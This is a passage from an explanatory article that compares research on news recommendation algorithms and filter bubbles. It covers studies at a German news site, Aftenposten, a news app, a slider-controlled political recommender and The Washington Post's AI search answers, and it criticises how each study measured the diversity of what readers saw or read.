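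The 6% figure is also hard to interpret because clicks on the slot were rare, about one in every 37 visits. Many readers probably clicked only once or twice under each version of the page. A reader who clicked once under each version scores 1 both times, whether or not personalization narrowed what they saw, so the average may understate the effect on frequent readers.

The abstract of an earlier version, *The Editor vs. The Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), had already reported that personalized recommendation reduced the diversity of what people read. That result doesn't seem to be in the published article, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024). Its abstract doesn't mention diversity of consumption, and its reference list no longer includes the research on political polarization that the 2021 version cited.

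The finding's absence doesn't show that it was wrong, since reviewers may have doubted it or the economists may have wanted a more focused article. But it wasn't a main outcome the economists had committed to in advance. They registered the trial as *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (2019) a year after the experiment ended and listed clicks as the only outcome, although their summary mentioned possible changes in which categories people read.

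### Combining editors and algorithms

The published article focuses on how editors and algorithms could work together. Peukert and colleagues estimate from the experiment's data that the best combination could increase clicks by up to 13%, though no site had run the combined system. The editors did relatively better when there was little personal data and when preferences varied more, so a site could use their order in those cases and the algorithm's choice in others. Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), adds that the findings may apply only to news sites that depend on advertising.

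The financial incentive to personalize was modest. In the 2021 version, the economists estimated that automating the order of the whole home page would earn this publisher about $18,000 a month in extra advertising, while a data scientist to run the system would cost about $7,000. The revenue estimate assumes that the 4% gain on one slot would apply to every article on the page.

Combining editors and algorithms could also ensure that readers still see some of the same stories. All visitors to the German site saw the same three stories at the top, and the algorithm affected only what appeared below them. At Harwick, an editor could fix the pool story in first place and let software choose what followed. The football fan might still not read it, but would see from the headline that the pool was going to shut.

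### A small amount of personalization at Aftenposten

*Aftenposten*, a leading Norwegian newspaper, uses a mixture of this kind. Editors place the first four articles on its front page and a few further down, and they choose the pool from which software fills most of the remaining places. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, report what happened when the newspaper personalized part of the software's ranking.

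The old ranking gave 50% of the weight to an article's popularity, 25% to its recency and initial news value, and 25% to its recent click-through rate. The new one reduced these to 40%, 20% and 20% and gave the remaining 20% to a prediction of how much the article would interest a particular reader. The prediction came from collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar reading histories have clicked. The test ran for 34 days from 30 November 2023 and included about 58,000 subscribers who read the newspaper on their phones.

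Subscribers with the personalized ranking saw 12% fewer articles but opened about 1% more. Together, these changes raised the click-through rate by 14.6%. The share of clicks that readers abandoned almost immediately stayed at 1.5%, so there was no sign that misleading headlines caused the extra clicks, although nobody compared the headlines with the articles.

The articles readers saw and the articles they opened both became slightly more varied. Holzleitner and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if all sections of the newspaper get equal attention and 1 if a single section gets it all. The index fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for articles seen and from 0.552 to 0.542 for articles opened. The software showed 245 different articles on an average day, compared with 142 under the old ranking.

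However, these figures combine the reading of everyone in each group, so they don't show whether individual readers saw a wider range. Suppose two people each read two football stories and one about the council. After personalization, one reads three football stories and the other reads three about the council. Their combined reading is more even, with football falling from two-thirds to half. But each person's concentration index has risen from 0.56 to 1, and they no longer read about any of the same subjects.

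The same problem applies to the increase in the number of different articles, because a personalized ranking shows different articles to different people. On a measure that did concern individual readers, the average share of a reader's clicks that went to popular articles fell from 87.6% to 84.0%. Holzleitner and colleagues welcome this as a reduction in popularity bias, but popular articles are also the ones readers are most likely to have in common.

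The researchers expect the change to make readers better informed in the long run, but they didn't test readers' knowledge. Three of the six work for Schibsted, which owns *Aftenposten*. The newspaper adopted the personalized ranking after the test.

### Recommendations and clicks in a news app

Someone can get varied recommendations and still read narrowly. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the variety of articles recommended to users of a mobile news app with the variety they read. The data ran from January to June 2026 and covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended articles and 17,512 clicks.

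The most common category made up 37% of all recommendations but 69% of all clicks. Part of this gap arose because people received many more recommendations than they clicked. To correct for this, Park repeatedly drew a random sample of each user's recommendations, equal in size to the number of articles that user had opened. On one entropy-based measure, most of the difference then disappeared, and among users with at least ten clicks it was close to zero.

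Among 251 users with enough data, the concentration index was still higher for clicks than for an equal number of recommendations, by 0.082. For the Harwick reader with a score of 0.38, an increase of that size would mean a drop from 2.6 effective subjects to 2.2.

The audit can't establish that the algorithm offers variety and readers reject it, or that it limits them to a few subjects, because everybody used the same app and no group went without personalized recommendations. The data therefore can't show whether the lists were narrower than unpersonalized ones would have been.

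Most clicks also had no clear connection with the lists. Of the clicks made on days when the app had recorded a recommendation list for that user, only 11.3% were on an article in the list. Choosing at random from all the articles recommended to anyone that day would have matched 9.1%. About two-thirds of all clicks came from headline sections of the app, and the rest came from category pages, the home feed and elsewhere. If those sections featured one category prominently, clicks would be concentrated in it whatever the recommendations contained.

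The records don't show whether users looked at the recommendations either. A list might have contained ten subjects, but the user saw only the top few before closing the app. If a click and a recommendation happened on the same day, the app didn't record which came first.

Park also compared people's clicks with the interests they had given the app. The category a person clicked most was among their stated interests 77% of the time. Matching each person's clicks with someone else's stated interests still gave 62%, because many people chose the same popular categories. The stated interests therefore reveal less about individuals than the 77% figure suggests.

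### When readers control the algorithm

One proposed remedy is to let people see and change what the system has inferred about them. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this with 102 American voters recruited in late 2021.

Participants first answered questions about 11 political topics, such as abortion, taxes and immigration. A recommender used their answers to choose from 35,000 political articles, each with a rating from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). It showed them one article at a time until they had voted 30 up or down, which took about an hour. Half the participants could only vote on articles or skip them. The other half could also use sliders to see and change the political stance and number of articles they were getting on each topic.

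Liu and colleagues measured extremeness as the average distance of the top 200 recommended articles from the political centre, regardless of whether they leaned left or right. They measured diversity separately, as how evenly the articles were spread over the five ratings. A feed of only centrist articles has the lowest possible extremeness, 0, but no political diversity, while a feed split equally between −2 and +2 has the highest possible extremeness even though it contains both sides.

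The sliders' effect depended on how extreme people's recommendations were at the start. Liu and colleagues divided participants into thirds on this measure. In the middle and most extreme thirds, people with sliders moved towards the centre by about 0.4 points, while people without them changed little. In the least extreme third, people with sliders moved 0.15 points towards the extremes, and people without them moved 0.12 points towards the centre.

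Some people therefore seem to have used the controls to get more partisan news than the system had chosen for them. The evidence is weak, because each third had only 34 people, split between the two versions, and the increase of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two versions in that third was significant by the usual standard (p = 0.034), but not after Liu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

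Political diversity fell by about the same amount with sliders as without them (0.17 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1). Many people with sliders moved away from an extreme, but they settled on a narrow range nearer the centre instead of asking for a mixture. Answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggested that the sliders had made people more aware of how little variety they were getting, but this didn't lead them to ask for more.

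A control panel on a real news site might have less effect. The experiment sent people to the sliders after every five articles, whereas most readers might never open the settings. The study also covered only political news, and an hour is too short to show whether people would change the settings again once they got bored.

### AI answers at The Washington Post

A recent experiment at *The Washington Post* seems to contradict the filter-bubble claim, though it tested AI answers in search rather than a personalized feed. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site in October and early November 2024. Some got only the usual list of articles, while others also got an AI-written answer above it, with links to up to five of the newspaper's articles.

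Lee and colleagues used software to divide the archive into 58 topics. They defined shared information as the 14 topics with the most readers in the ordinary search group. Readers who got AI answers received 69% more shared information on average. The effective number of topics per reader, calculated with the entropy formula, rose from 4.58 to 5.55. By these measures, readers saw a broader range of news and had more of it in common.

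Both results depend on counting an AI answer as something the reader consumed. Whenever the site displayed an answer, Lee and colleagues gave it as much weight as an opened article and divided that weight among the topics of the articles it cited. Even readers who ignored the answer were therefore counted as having consumed it. Since an answer could draw on five articles, it could add several topics at once.

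When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, they found no statistically significant difference in how concentrated each reader's topics were. The share of readers who opened an article mainly about a shared topic fell slightly, from 36.9% to 35.1%. When the answers were also counted, 55.4% of readers received something about a shared topic. The answers clearly put more topics on people's screens, but the experiment can't show how much of this added material people read.

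Shared topics also fell from about 50% of what the average reader consumed to 46%, because consumption of them rose by 69% while consumption of the other 44 topics rose by 95%. Readers had more in common in absolute terms because they consumed more of everything, partly by searching 29% more often.

When only opened articles were counted, reading still shifted slightly towards less popular topics and became less concentrated across the group as a whole. As at *Aftenposten*, this result pools readers together, so it can occur even if no individual reads more widely.

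Lee and colleagues counted two answers on the same topic as shared information, even if the answers contained different facts. For example, one answer about immigration could cover border crossings and another could cover visas for nurses. The researchers inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited and didn't check whether the text agreed with those articles. AI summaries of news have often contained errors, so some of the additional shared information may have been wrong.

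### Why the studies disagree

The experiments and audits gave different answers partly because they made different comparisons.

| Setting | Comparison | Whose news | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German news site | Algorithm or editors filling one slot | Each reader's clicks on that slot | Narrower with the algorithm |
| *Aftenposten* | Ranking with or without a personal score | All readers' news combined | Slightly more varied with the personal score |
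| News app | Clicks or recommendations for the same users | Each user's news | Clicks narrower than recommendations |
| Political recommender | With or without sliders | Each person's recommendations | Less diverse over time in both groups |
| *Washington Post* search | With or without AI answers | Each reader's topics, and all readers' combined | Broader per reader only if answers count as consumption |

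The results from Germany and Norway could both be right. The German algorithm replaced a story that an editor had chosen for a general audience with one from a category the reader already liked. At *Aftenposten*, personalization replaced part of a formula that gave half its weight to popularity and so showed everyone many of the same articles. Any new factor in that formula, even a random one, would probably have spread readers' attention over more articles.

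The two algorithms also learned from readers in different ways. The German system relied heavily on each person's favourite categories, which Claussen and colleagues consider the main cause of the narrowing. Collaborative filtering can introduce a football fan to cycling or local politics because other football fans read about them.

According to Claussen and colleagues, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found in an experiment on a shopping site that collaborative filtering made each customer's purchases more varied but the site's total sales less varied, because customers bought a wider range of products but converged on the same ones. A pooled measure would have shown narrowing even though each customer's purchases became broader, the reverse of the invented example of the two Norwegian readers. Pooled figures can therefore mislead in either direction, and *Aftenposten*'s don't show whether its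 readers entered a filter bubble or escaped one.

The length of the studies may explain some of the remaining differences. The narrowing in Germany grew over repeated visits, so a test that lasts an hour or a month could miss most of it. But *Aftenposten*'s system started with three weeks of each subscriber's clicks, so its recommendations used more personal data on the first day than many of the German readers' recommendations ever did.

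Most of these studies also measured the variety of topics, while worries about filter bubbles are often about politics. The Harwick reader who divides their time between football, the council and films would have the same concentration index even if every article about the council came from its fiercest critics. Of the five recent studies, only the one with the sliders rated the political stance of the articles. In that study, the range of views shrank whether or not people had the sliders.
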